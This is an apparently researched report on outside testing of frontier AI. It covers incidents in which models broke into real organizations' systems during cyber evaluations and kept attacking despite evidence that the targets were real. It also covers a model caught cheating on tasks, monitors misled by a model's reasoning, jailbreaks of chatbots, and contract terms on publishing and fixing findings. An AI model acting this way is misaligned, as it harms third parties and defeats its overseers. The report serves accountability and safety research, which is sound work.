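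Anthropic found out about its incidents only because it went looking after OpenAI's disclosure. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 past runs and found six in which its models had gained unauthorized access to three real organizations. In four runs, Opus 4.7 attacked the site with the matching name and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In the fifth, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems ran before the public registry removed it. In the sixth, an internal research model broke into an unrelated company and stopped when it concluded that its target was real.

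Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports Anthropic's explanation that a misunderstanding with its partner, Irregular, had left the test environment connected to the internet. Anthropic wrote the instructions that ruled out internet access, and Irregular supplied the machines that had it. Each seems to have relied on the other, and neither tested the connection. The two organizations Anthropic was initially able to reach had not noticed the intrusions.

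Nobody found the problem sooner partly because it was so rare. It occurred in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500, so someone who read 300 transcripts chosen at random would have had about a 1% chance of seeing even one case. Before the incidents, Anthropic had generally run automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts from such tests. Irregular puts the rate at fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations and says the problem usually began late in a run, after hundreds of steps. Irregular normally has 48 to 72 hours to complete thousands of simulations, which leaves little time for careful reading.

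Even the review of 141,006 runs was incomplete, because its automated search missed a set of transcripts from runs with internet access. Anthropic found these transcripts in August while assembling records for METR. They contained a fourth incident, in which an early version of Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems in January after it was unable to abort its task. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious (Anthropic, 2026). The company deserves credit for correcting its account, but it did so because an outside reviewer was about to read the records.

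The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* interprets the four incidents as a failure in the test supply chain, since one vendor had built all the environments. That explains how the models reached the internet but not why they behaved differently once there, a question AISI and Anthropic investigated in the autumn.

### Why a model's account of its beliefs is weak evidence

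In July, Anthropic argued that its models had attacked real systems because they believed the systems were simulated. By September, it regretted making such strong claims based only on what the models had written. When its researchers replayed the Mythos 5 incident with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model became more likely to mention possible harm but kept attacking. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. When other copies of Mythos 5 saw the same evidence without the earlier steps, they were much more likely to recognize that the internet was real. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning was biased toward whatever let it finish the task.

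Anthropic and AISI reached similar conclusions about the July attack on the software project. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the exercise at AISI and found that Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* (The Indian Express, 2026) reports that the attack rate did not fall when AISI's researchers edited the model's summary of its work to make clear that the target was a real person unconnected with the test. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* (Kumari, 2026) reports that in Anthropic's own replays, Mythos 5 began the attack 83% of the time, compared with between 0% and 13% for three other models.

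Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat harmful behavior as important evidence of misalignment even when the model reasons that it is in a simulation. This seems right, because that reasoning may be an excuse the model could also use against a real target. Good behavior is weaker evidence, since a model that behaves well because it recognizes a test may behave worse elsewhere. Testers should therefore give more weight to harmful behavior than to good behavior.

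The rule can be unfair to a model that correctly identifies a harmless exercise, since a capture-the-flag task is an instruction to attack. The best solution is to vary the evidence that the target is real, as both organizations did, and see whether the model stops when that evidence is clear.

Progress can also be harder to judge when newer models recognize that they are being tested. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30% of Anthropic's replications of a capture-the-flag task with no permitted solution, compared with 80% for Mythos 5. But the two newer models always stated first, correctly, that the environment was simulated. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) notes that AISI and Anthropic disagree on whether better training or awareness of the test explains the newer models' better behavior. In September,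 however, AISI found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorized attacks of this kind in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models.

### Rules for testers

Outside testers need their own rules because they can harm people who never agreed to take part. A developer can authorize attacks on its own model, but not on someone else's website.

The model's instructions should state which systems it may attack, what it may do to them and how it may use any outside connection. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) advises testers to phrase limits as orders, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than descriptions, such as "You do not have internet access". A description can turn out to be false, as it did at Irregular, which gives the model a reason to treat whatever it finds as part of the exercise. Testers also need to check that the task can be solved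 within the limits.

**Isolation.** By default, a cyber test should have no internet access, and someone should check this before every evaluation. Anthropic also wants testers to have the model look for ways out of the environment beforehand, under close supervision and ideally inside a second sealed environment. Testers should recheck fictional names before each run, because someone may have registered a matching domain since the last one.

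**Monitoring.** A person or program should watch the test as it runs and compare the model's actions with the written limits. They should check network traffic as closely as the model's reasoning. When Anthropic tested new monitors that read its models' reasoning after the fact, the monitors missed the Mythos 5 package incident because the model's reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. AISI's alert came from network traffic, which a model's reasoning can't change.

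Testers should agree in advance on stop conditions, such as any contact with a system that isn't on the list, and the monitor should end the run when one is met, without waiting for a meeting. The model also needs a way to stop, since the January incident suggests what can happen when an agent tries to abandon its task and can't.

Anthropic identified its first three incidents by July 24 and contacted Irregular and the affected organizations on July 27. Irregular told OpenAI about its models on July 29. AISI discovered the activity in its own test on July 28 and told OpenAI on August 3. A contract should set a deadline, perhaps 24 hours, for notifying anyone whose systems a test has touched and the developers of the models involved, even if the facts are still incomplete.

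A commentary in SC Media points out that most contracts require a tester to report only incidents in the client's own project. The writer argues that a tester who finds a serious defect in shared equipment during one client's test should tell every client whose tests ran on the same configuration.

For each run, the tester should record the date, the version of the environment, the actual network settings, the list of targets, the model and its safeguards, and a reference to the stored logs. The commentary recommends giving clients a right to have old runs checked against any defect discovered later. This works only if the logs still exist when the defect is discovered. In August, Anthropic could investigate an incident from January because the transcripts still existed.

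### Who holds the testers to account

AISI disclosed much more detail than Irregular. AISI named the models, counted the incidents, gave times and released some of its prompts. Irregular used words such as "a handful" and gave no total. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, complained that Irregular's account contained no dates, no named people responsible for repairs and no criteria for checking the repairs. "Nothing in the post is falsifiable by an outside reader," he told The Record (*Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*). Irregular had reasons for caution, since it had to respect its clients' own disclosures and its audit was still under way, but it could have given a count of incidents without revealing anything confidential.

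AISI answers to the government department it belongs to, and it planned an independent review by METR. Irregular answers mainly to the developers that hire it, which can switch to another tester. The third parties whose systems the models entered had no such power, and at least two of them learned of the intrusions from Anthropic. It is unclear whether any regulator is investigating.

METR also agreed to investigate Anthropic's incidents. The agreement initially ran for eight weeks. It gave METR access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to employees, who could share confidential information. This is much better than a company reviewing itself. However, if the same few organizations test the models and investigate each other's accidents, the field will need some reviewers from outside it, perhaps from computer security, where such investigations are routine.

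### How developers changed their terms

Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on July 23 and kept external evaluations of unreleased models on hold while it worked out new conditions. By the end of August, it had asked every organization that tests unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to these conditions, which include isolation by default, a check that each task has a solution, written limits, and live monitoring that can end a run. Testers who want internet access must first establish with Anthropic whether they can reliably detect and stop a model that leaves its permitted scope. Anthropic adopted the same practices for its own tests.

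OpenAI promised on August 4 to review how it agrees on scope with testers, how it handles requests for internet access or weaker safeguards, and what it expects on isolation, monitoring, stopping and notification. The promise did not include new terms.

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests. It also scanned about 40,000 old transcripts for similar behavior, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* (2026). On October 1, AISI announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it had tightened its internet controls, introduced live monitoring and changed how it designs evaluations. It could then resume most of its work. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that open internet access is no longer standard in AISI's cyber tests.

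These conditions are reasonable, but they give developers a new way to influence their testers. If testers need a developer's approval for internet access, the developer could refuse a tester whose last report was harsh and cite safety as the reason. The contract should therefore list the technical conditions for approval and let someone other than the developer settle disputes.

Tighter isolation also makes tests less accurate. Real attackers use the internet, and Irregular argues that some simulations lose their purpose without it. A model tested in a sealed network may score lower than it would have in July, even if its abilities haven't changed. Anyone comparing cyber results from before and after the summer of 2026 should first check whether the testers reran an older model under the new rules.

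## Publishing the findings

Developers often decide how much testers may publish, and therefore how much the public learns from a test. *Audit Cards* (2025), which proposes a standard way to report outside evaluations, warns that selective reporting can make even a rigorous evaluation misleading, and that companies have strong incentives to influence what the report contains. Testers therefore need a secure right to publish, even when they have good access and a sound method.

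### OpenAI's contract terms

In November 2025, OpenAI published excerpts from its agreements with outside assessors. It calls the excerpts illustrative, and they probably come from more than one agreement, since the assessor is called a "Supplier" in some passages and a "Researcher" in another. A given assessor may have signed different terms.

One clause lets testers use their work for noncommercial research, teaching and academic publication, provided they don't reveal confidential information without OpenAI's written permission. They also need OpenAI's written approval before they publish or disclose anything, so in practice the clause only lets them ask to publish. OpenAI says it reviews drafts for confidentiality and factual accuracy, but the clause doesn't limit it to those grounds. The clause also sets no deadline for an answer, so OpenAI could delay an awkward report until well after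 a launch without ever rejecting it.

OpenAI's definition of confidential information includes its unreleased models, their outputs and any work a tester creates with them. A result falls under this definition if the exact version tested is not public on the day the tester wants to publish. Suppose a red team tests an early checkpoint, the launch version and a helpful-only version. The definition stops covering the launch version's results on release day, although a broader clause still makes all the tester's work for OpenAI confidential. OpenAI normally never releases the other two versions, so their results stay confidential and nobody can reproduce them with an ordinary account.

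The terms of the agreement are confidential too, so a tester may need approval to tell readers that a paragraph needed approval.

In one excerpt, the duty of confidentiality ends after two years, except for trade secrets. That is a long time for an AI model. Testers could publish results about GPT-5 prototypes, for example, only in 2027, when few people will still care. The same excerpt allows disclosures that a law or court requires, if OpenAI gets a chance to take part in the proceeding. It has no exception for a tester who voluntarily takes an alarming result to a regulator.

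Readers of a report published under these terms can't tell what OpenAI asked the tester to remove, or whether OpenAI refused to approve a report by another tester. When a tester publishes nothing, it may have found nothing, run out of time or failed to get permission.

OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post on its June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). METR had an informal understanding that they would check only for confidential information and intellectual property, and it changed no conclusions as a result of the review. But METR warned that OpenAI "would have had the legal right" to block conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information, and that the public should not treat the evaluation as robust oversight.

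The post OpenAI approved reported that METR had caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than any public model it had tested with the same software. METR estimated that the model could complete tasks that take a person about 11 hours if cheating counts as failure, and more than 270 hours if cheating counts as success, but it considered neither figure reliable.

This is good evidence that OpenAI did not use its power to hide bad news about that model. It is weaker evidence about OpenAI's reviews in general, because the public never sees a report that a developer has blocked. An informal understanding also gives a tester little protection if its relationship with the developer deteriorates.

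Testers can at least list what they cut from a report. Lucas Sato of METR did so for an earlier report that OpenAI had reviewed. The cuts included details of a checklist of assurances, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and context about an interim report. Sato thought the review was reasonable and wrote that the cuts did not affect METR's conclusions or tone. He posted the list in an online comment, where most readers of the report would not have seen it.

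### Terms at other developers

Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) compares eight developers, using their publications and their answers to a survey.

| Developer and model | Outside testers named | Who may publish |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Nine | Testers, freely if they test the released model independently, or with approval for earlier work |
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Two | Testers, after company review and possible redaction |
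| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | Google's staff wrote the reports |
| xAI, Grok 4 | None | Testers, after company review and possible redaction |
| Z.ai, GLM-4.6 | One | Testers, without approval, once the model is out |
| Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud | None | No outside testing mentioned |

OpenAI also has the final say over what its system cards include about outside tests. Being free to publish tests of the released model is still useful, because a red team can repeat its attacks after launch and report which ones still work.

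Z.ai's written terms are the most generous, but its tester is a Chinese academy that belongs to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, so the ministry's approval may matter as well as the company's. xAI's testers have some right to publish, but xAI hasn't named them, so outsiders can't ask whether they have used that right.

Anthropic gives more freedom to the outsiders who review its risk reports, which assess the dangers of all its current models together. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), these reviewers must protect confidential information but can otherwise publish what they like, including concerns about how Anthropic behaved during the review. The promise doesn't extend to people who test its models. Anthropic also commits to a full review in only two cases. One is when a report covers a model able to automate AI research and the public version omits too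 much for outsiders to judge the conclusions. The other is when its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, asks for one.

METR has published at least one critical review of Anthropic's work. In May, METR (2026) reviewed a section of Anthropic's February risk report in which Anthropic argued that the risk of its models causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low. METR, which had seen non-public material, concluded that the section did not adequately support this claim.

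Less is public about the terms of METR's largest project, the Frontier Risk Report of May 2026. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models and to information about how they used them. METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", meaning agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation. The *Progress Report* describes the access but not what the companies could review or block. METR negotiated agreements with the companies, with advice from its law firm, Neal & Leroy (2026), and could ask them to let it publish the relevant clauses. METR also summarizes its conclusion for the four companies as a group, which makes it hard to demand an answer from any one of them.

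METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* labels every model evaluation it lists either "Partnership" or "No company involvement", a simple practice that other evaluators could copy. Twelve of the 15 evaluations are partnerships, and the other three cover Chinese models from DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen family.

### Separating good reasons from bad news

Testers and developers have good reasons to keep some information secret. AAIMES Network's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a guide from the international network of government testing bodies, makes openness the default but lists three kinds of material to withhold. Question sets about weapons may contain the knowledge the test is meant to keep from the public. A detailed account of a jailbreak shows others how to repeat it. Test questions, if published, can leak into training data.

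Developers also have trade secrets, such as how they train a model. Users have a right to privacy, so a report on the incident in which Opus 4.7 reached several hundred rows of real data should not print those rows.

None of these reasons justifies hiding that a test took place or that the model did badly. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* discloses that a version of the model called "railfree" found a way past some of the systems that screen orders for synthetic DNA. SecureBio adds that the method would be inconvenient for a criminal to use, and its summary gives no instructions for carrying it out.

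A contract can distinguish legitimate secrecy from attempts to avoid embarrassment with a fairly simple rule. The developer may remove a passage only on a ground listed in the contract, and the report must show where the passage was and which ground applies. Every redaction must also have an end date, except for personal data, which should stay out permanently. For a jailbreak, the date could be 90 days after the repair. Instructions for making a toxin don't get safer with time, so the date should trigger a review by someone outside the company instead of automatic publication.

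If a developer would gladly announce that its filter stopped all 400 attacks, it can't reasonably call the number a trade secret when 11 get through. It does have a good reason to withhold the wording of those 11 attacks, because publishing it would help future attackers.

California already has part of this rule. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a copy of the statute, permits redactions needed to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The developer must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. Anthropic's policy lists similar grounds, adds personal privacy and leaves the list open-ended. Anthropic promises to disclose every redaction in the public version and aims to give a brief reason. Neither the law nor the policy requires a company to restore the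 redacted text later.

An outsider who has read the full text can check whether the developer's stated reasons for redactions are accurate. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) examines five redactions in a report on Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had attributed four of them to intellectual property, but METR found that one of those four contained no intellectual property and was only commercially sensitive. METR also thought that Anthropic could have published part of one passage with little harm. METR agreed with Anthropic that none of the five redactions hid much that the public needed to understand the risk, and the redacted text had little influence on METR's conclusions.

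Reviewers who check a report's redactions can't see what the company never wrote down. Anthropic privately answered more than two dozen questions from METR. It told METR that an automated scan of its training environments had failed to run on 4% of them, and that there were methodological problems in its tests of whether Opus 4.6 could carry out suspicious side tasks unnoticed. METR included both facts in its review but did not assess whether Anthropic should have put each such detail in the report. A developer that must mark every redaction has a reason to leave awkward material out of the first draft. The best protection against this is a fixed list of what every report must contain.

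### Three versions of one report

The AAIMES Network suggests giving different amounts of detail to the public, to trusted bodies such as governments, and to the developer, which needs a full description of a weakness to fix it. A company's board needs its own version too, because the directors have to decide whether management's response is good enough.

In the earlier hypothetical example, 11 of 400 attempts got past the biological safeguards of version 3.2. The public summary would give those numbers, the test conditions and a general description of the attack, such as "we disguised the subject of the request". The board's version would add how the weakness arose, which managers knew about it, what the repair would cost and whether the testers thought it would work, but would omit the 11 prompts because the directors don't need them. The regulator's version would include the prompts and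 transcripts, under tight security, along with the testers' original draft and every change the developer requested.

The numbers and conclusions must be the same in all three versions. The testers should write the public summary themselves and send the regulator its copy directly, so that the developer can't give the regulator a milder account.

Anthropic's policy for its risk reports already works roughly like this. The board, the Long-Term Benefit Trust and at least 200 employees get the full text, and other regular staff get a version with minimal redactions. Outside reviewers see everything except what Anthropic must withhold for legal reasons. Sharing the full text with 200 employees is a useful safeguard, since any of them could notice that the public version gives a false impression. But the policy doesn't include any regulator among the recipients. Large developers do send California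 confidential summaries of the risks from using their models internally, normally every three months, but the state has no general right to see outside testers' reports.

### What the public version must include

The left column of this table lists seven things a public report on an outside test should state. The other columns compare the list with Google's documentation for Gemini 2.5 Pro, as the Future of Life Institute recorded it, and with METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol.

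| The report should state | Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | GPT-5.6 Sol (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Who tested | Civil society and commercial organizations, unnamed | METR |
| Which version | The preview of May 6 | The final checkpoint and a "railfree" version |
| What access they had | Inputs and outputs only, with safety filters off and a cap on requests | The model, its raw reasoning traces and answers to a questionnaire |
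| For how long | Three to five weeks at most | Not stated |
| Who paid | Google DeepMind | METR takes no payment but receives free access, as it states elsewhere |
| What they found | Google's staff rated the severity and wrote the reports | METR's own account |
| What was removed | No disclosure recorded | No conclusions, but METR doesn't list other changes |

Google's most serious omission is the testers' names. Without them, readers can't look into the testers' ties to Google or ask them whether Google described their work fairly. The Gemini column also makes Google's public report look more complete than it probably was, because the Institute combined that report with Google's survey answers. The entries on access and duration closely resemble other companies' survey answers, which suggests they came from the survey.

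METR's post is better but would still fail, because readers need to know whether METR had four days or four weeks, and they need a list like Sato's in the report itself.

The report should also state the uncertainty of any numerical finding. The AAIMES Network gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. The 95% confidence interval for that score is 74% to 89%, so another model that scores 87 may not be better. AEF-1, the evaluators' own standard, already covers several items on the list.

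### How completely developers report outside tests

Evidence from 2025 and 2026 suggests that most developers would do badly on this list. University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* reports that 23 of the 30 AI agents a Cambridge-led team examined came with no data from third-party testing. Only four had a system card of their own. Some of these agents run on models that outsiders have tested, but a test of the model alone may miss what happens when the agent can browse, buy and send email.

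Even the more careful developers leave out useful details that their competitors publish. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares the chemical and biological tests in the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were among the most detailed. Each report contained useful details that the others lacked, so each company could have disclosed more.

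The largest study, *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026), covers benchmarks rather than red-teaming. It analyzed about 100,000 published results for 5,816 models and found that 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. Where a developer and an outsider had both reported a result, the outsiders supplied 16.6% of these settings and the developers supplied none. For 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had reported results, so readers usually had nothing to compare a developer's number with. Missing details are probably an even bigger problem in red-teaming, where results vary more between testers.

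Developers have made some progress. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) ranks OpenAI first of nine companies for risk assessment, partly because of its varied work with outside testers. But the highest grade in that category was C+, and four companies failed. California's disclosure rule may not improve reporting much, since a company can comply within its system card, perhaps with only a sentence or two about outside testers.

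All these studies omit tests that left no public trace, because nobody can count them. According to METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026), only the researchers directly involved in METR's most sensitive projects know which developer they are working with, and they refer to the project by a codename. That secrecy is reasonable before a launch, but afterward the developer should publish a list of every outside test of the model, with the testers' names and dates, including tests that produced no public report. Journalists and regulators could then compare the list with the public reports and contact the testers whose work was not reported.

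## Getting the company to respond

A developer can let its testers publish everything and still not fix the flaws they found. In November 2026, Stephen Casper, Kunal Singh, Max Kamachee and Jonas Raedler published *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, a Belfer Center study of how often developers act on outside findings. For 86% of the findings that met their criteria for significant risk, they could not find an adequate response that the company had publicly documented.

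### How the Belfer study counted responses

The researchers examined 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organizations published between March 2023 and August 2026. They identified 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models and kept the 211 that were adverse, came from an empirical test, concerned an identifiable model or developer, and might be credible safety hazards under frontier developers' own published safety frameworks.

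Using the companies' frameworks makes the results harder for companies to dismiss, but it excludes harms those frameworks don't cover. Most frameworks concentrate on catastrophes, so evidence that a chatbot gives worse medical advice to women would probably be excluded.

The researchers had also set criteria for significant risk, and 179 findings met them. For each one, they looked for a specific mitigation proportionate to the risk, such as a model change, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. A mitigation counted only if the company had publicly documented and explicitly attributed it. Only 25 of the 179 findings had such a mitigation.

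Two cases illustrate this definition. After the US government's testers found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent in 2025, OpenAI published an account of the flaws, credited the testers and described the repair, which would count as a response. In November 2024, the US and British institutes reported that an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave jailbreakers "answers that should have been prevented". In FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation*, an Anthropic spokesperson called third-party testing critical and looked forward to more of it, but this would not count as a response because the spokesperson mentioned no repair.

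A few months later, Anthropic presented its Constitutional Classifiers. The institutes' finding may have contributed to the classifiers, or Anthropic may have planned them anyway. Outsiders can't tell which from the statement, so the study requires attribution.

The researchers also documented effects on public policy for 40 of the 211 findings, but only one case involved binding action.

### No response or no record

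The 86% figure measures missing documentation, and developers surely responded in some of those cases without documenting it. A developer may keep a repair quiet because describing it would help attackers. It may also retrain a model and fix dozens of reported flaws at once without listing them. *Unmitigated?* (2026), which examines how the world's largest companies respond to AI risks, has the same limitation and acknowledges that relying on public documents probably made it underestimate what companies do.

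For most of the 179 findings to have received an adequate response, companies would have had to fix at least 65 of the 154, or about 42%, without documenting it. That is possible, but it would mean that companies handled far more findings silently than publicly, and kept quiet about some fixes that would have earned them praise.

Factors other than neglect may also explain some of the missing responses. A company had only about three months to respond to a finding from August 2026 before the study appeared. Some companies may have retired the model, and others may have had good reasons to reject a finding. However, the definition requires a documented mitigation but not proof that it worked, so the 25 documented responses may include mitigations that failed.

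To tell whether a company ignored the findings or acted on them without saying so, someone would have to repeat the original attacks and ask to see the company's dated records.

| | The company has a dated record of a repair | The company has no record |
|---|---|---|
| The attack still works | The repair failed | The company probably did nothing |
| The attack no longer works | The company probably fixed the flaw without telling the public | An unrelated change may have stopped the attack |

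Researchers could do this for a random sample of perhaps 40 of the 154 findings. They should vary each attack a little, since a filter may recognize only the original wording. Companies would have to share the records, or a regulator would have to demand them. *Unmitigated?* suggests surveys and interviews for the same purpose, with incident reports and enforcement actions as independent evidence.

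Whether a developer ignored the flaws or fixed them without saying so matters a great deal for safety but less for accountability. A developer that quietly repaired all 154 flaws would have made its models safer, but it would not have explained its conduct to anyone who could judge it, which Bovens's definition of accountability requires.

### Two cases with written replies

OpenAI's review of gpt-oss, its open-weight model, shows that a developer can keep a proper record of how it responds to recommendations. Outside reviewers spent several weeks examining how OpenAI had tried to make the model dangerous through fine-tuning, and submitted structured recommendations. OpenAI's research paper and system card list the recommendations it adopted and give its reasons for rejecting the others, so outsiders can dispute particular decisions.

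But this was an easy case. Before release, the reviewers recommended better tests, and a company can usually adopt such advice without withdrawing a product or admitting that it harmed anyone. The review shows that the format works, but not that OpenAI would use it for an embarrassing flaw in a model that millions of people already use.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, obtained written replies in a more adversarial setting. In covert tests in spring 2026, its investigators got past the safeguards of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) reports that they gave two platforms a scenario involving an explosive device and the other two a scenario involving an attack on the electrical grid. The investigators obtained usable information from each platform in less than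 12 hours.

All four developers replied, and GAO answered some of their objections. It agreed with Anthropic that the tests involved too few trials for statistical significance and could not show which platform was safest. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) reports that Anthropic also questioned whether a chatbot gave an attacker any advantage over an ordinary internet search. GAO accepted that a controlled comparison would be useful but said that measuring any speed advantage was outside the investigation's scope. This gap is significant because a plan that anyone could assemble just as quickly with a search engine would be weak evidence that chatbots are dangerous.

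OpenAI went beyond a written reply and reran the requests behind 325 of ChatGPT's responses on its newer GPT-6 Astra, which generally refused more often or offered safer alternatives. GAO did not verify this retest. Google and SpaceXAI also described improvements since the tests. GAO withheld which platform had produced which result, so the public can't match any of these improvements to a specific failure.

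The exchange still comes closer to accountability than a typical system card does. GAO can't order a company to change anything, but it reports to people who can. Senator Maggie Hassan, who requested the audit, will chair the Senate's homeland security committee in the new Congress and plans an early hearing on AI risks.

### Borrowing a procedure from other industries

Brundage and colleagues point out that AI gets less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or food. Casper and his coauthors at the Belfer Center compared AI evaluators with oversight bodies for food, drugs, energy, transportation and finance, and concluded that formal procedures for response, repair, verification and follow-up could make companies respond more consistently. A contract or law could build such procedures mostly from existing rules.

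**Severity classes.** The US Food and Drug Administration divides product recalls into three classes. Class I covers products with a reasonable chance of causing serious harm to health or death, Class II mostly covers temporary or reversible harm, and Class III covers products unlikely to cause harm. A red team could similarly classify its findings by their worst realistic result. If the developer disputes the class, someone named in the contract should decide, and the deadlines should keep running in the meantime so that the developer can't gain weeks by arguing.

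**Deadlines.** In 2019 the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, ordered federal agencies to repair critical flaws in their internet-facing systems within 15 days and the next most serious flaws within 30. An agency that missed a deadline had to submit a plan for finishing the work. AI developers may need longer for some repairs, because retraining a model takes more time than patching a line of code. They can usually contain a flaw much faster, for example by disabling the affected feature. The procedure should therefore set separate deadlines for containment and repair.

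**A written reply.** When the National Transportation Safety Board sends a recommendation to the US Secretary of Transportation, the Secretary has 90 days to say in writing whether the department will adopt all, part or none of it. The reply must include a timetable for adopted measures and reasons for any refusal. Ninety days is too long for a model that changes every six weeks. The 14 days in the FRONTIER Act would suit most findings, and a week would be reasonable for Class I. The reply could also name who is responsible for each change, as *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) suggests.

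The payment card industry's security standard requires companies to repeat penetration testing after fixing a vulnerability, to confirm that the fix worked. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) proposes something similar for AI. The company would send a record of what it did and why to its verifier and the body that oversees the verifier. The verifier would then retest the system in the settings where people use it and check whether the fix had broken anything related. The people who found the flaw should normally do the retest, because they know which variations are most likely to get around a superficial fix.

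**Escalation.** If a US company's financial auditor finds a serious illegal act and management doesn't correct it, the auditor must tell the board. The board then has one business day to inform the Securities and Exchange Commission. If the board doesn't, the auditor must send the Commission its own report within another business day. Most red teams have no such duty, and a confidentiality clause like OpenAI's may forbid them to contact a regulator voluntarily. The contract has to name a regulator and give testers permission to report to it.

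### One finding from report to repair

The timetable below applies this procedure to the earlier made-up finding, in which 11 of 400 attempts got past the biological safeguards of version 3.2.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| March 6 | The testers send the developer the 11 successful attacks and put the finding in Class I. |
| March 7 | The developer temporarily blocks all detailed questions on the subject, including legitimate ones. |
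| March 13 | The developer replies in writing. Filter 7 reads each message separately and misses requests spread over several messages. The head of safeguards will replace it by March 21. The company rejects a second recommendation, to ban users after three blocked questions, because it would affect too many biology students. |
| March 21 | The developer installs filter 8 and lifts the temporary block. |
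| March 26 | The testers report that all 11 old attacks fail, but 6 of 200 new variations succeed. They ask for the block back, and management refuses because customers have complained. |
| March 28 | The testers tell the board, which restores the block and informs the regulator the next day. |
| April 16 | The developer installs filter 9, which reads whole conversations. |
| April 20 | The testers' 3,000 automated attempts all fail, and so do two experts who attack the filter for 40 hours each. The testers close the finding, and the developer publishes the dates and its replies. |

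The first retest is the most important step. Filter 8 stopped every attack the developer had seen, so a retest with only the original attacks would have closed the finding on March 26. The new variations succeeded 3% of the time, about as often as the original attacks had before the filter.

Researchers could also use the published record to check how the company responded, even if the record left out the attacks. They could see that the company missed its 15-day repair deadline by 26 days, kept the product partly restricted for most of that time, and needed its board to intervene once.

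Deadlines can encourage hasty repairs, such as a filter that also blocks harmless biology questions. The testers should therefore include harmless questions in the retest and report how many the repaired system refuses. The company should be able to get an extension if it keeps the containment measure in place and publishes its reason for the delay.

Testers may exaggerate a finding's severity to attract attention, or understate it to please a client. Recording how often the person who settles disputes changes a team's severity classifications would help to expose both habits. A developer must also be free to reject a finding, provided it gives reasons specific enough to check. Another expert can check a claim that the information is in standard textbooks, but not a general assurance that the company takes safety seriously.

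### Who can impose consequences

Patricia Paskov of AVERI described evaluation to NPR as a cycle of testing, fixing and testing again before a developer decides whether to release a model. A developer that finds this cycle inconvenient needs a reason to continue it, and several groups can give it one.

The press can act fastest. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes how outside evaluators' work has made the public more aware of AI's risks. OpenAI promised embedded assessors in September, after details of the attack on Hugging Face had alarmed the field. But publicity works best for dramatic events. Few newspapers would keep reporting on a filter that fails 3% of the time while the company repairs it twice, and journalists can't require a retest.

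Business customers can apply more precise pressure through their contracts. A bank could reserve the right to stop paying if a Class I finding stays open past the deadline, but it would need to know about the finding. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* proposes giving a company that uses a frontier model the results relevant to its own setting, without the developer's trade secrets. Customers have less power when every supplier has the same weakness, as in GAO's tests.

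Insurers could charge a developer more while serious findings remain open, or refuse to cover one that doesn't allow retests. Property insurers already inspect buildings and ask owners to install sprinklers. But insurers have much less data on failures of frontier models than on fires, and the richest developers could choose to cover many of their own losses.

Regulators can fine a developer or keep a model off the market where a law gives them that power, but they first need to receive the findings and be willing to act on them. The Belfer Center data contain only one binding action, which suggests that outside findings have rarely led to one.

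### California's suit against OpenAI

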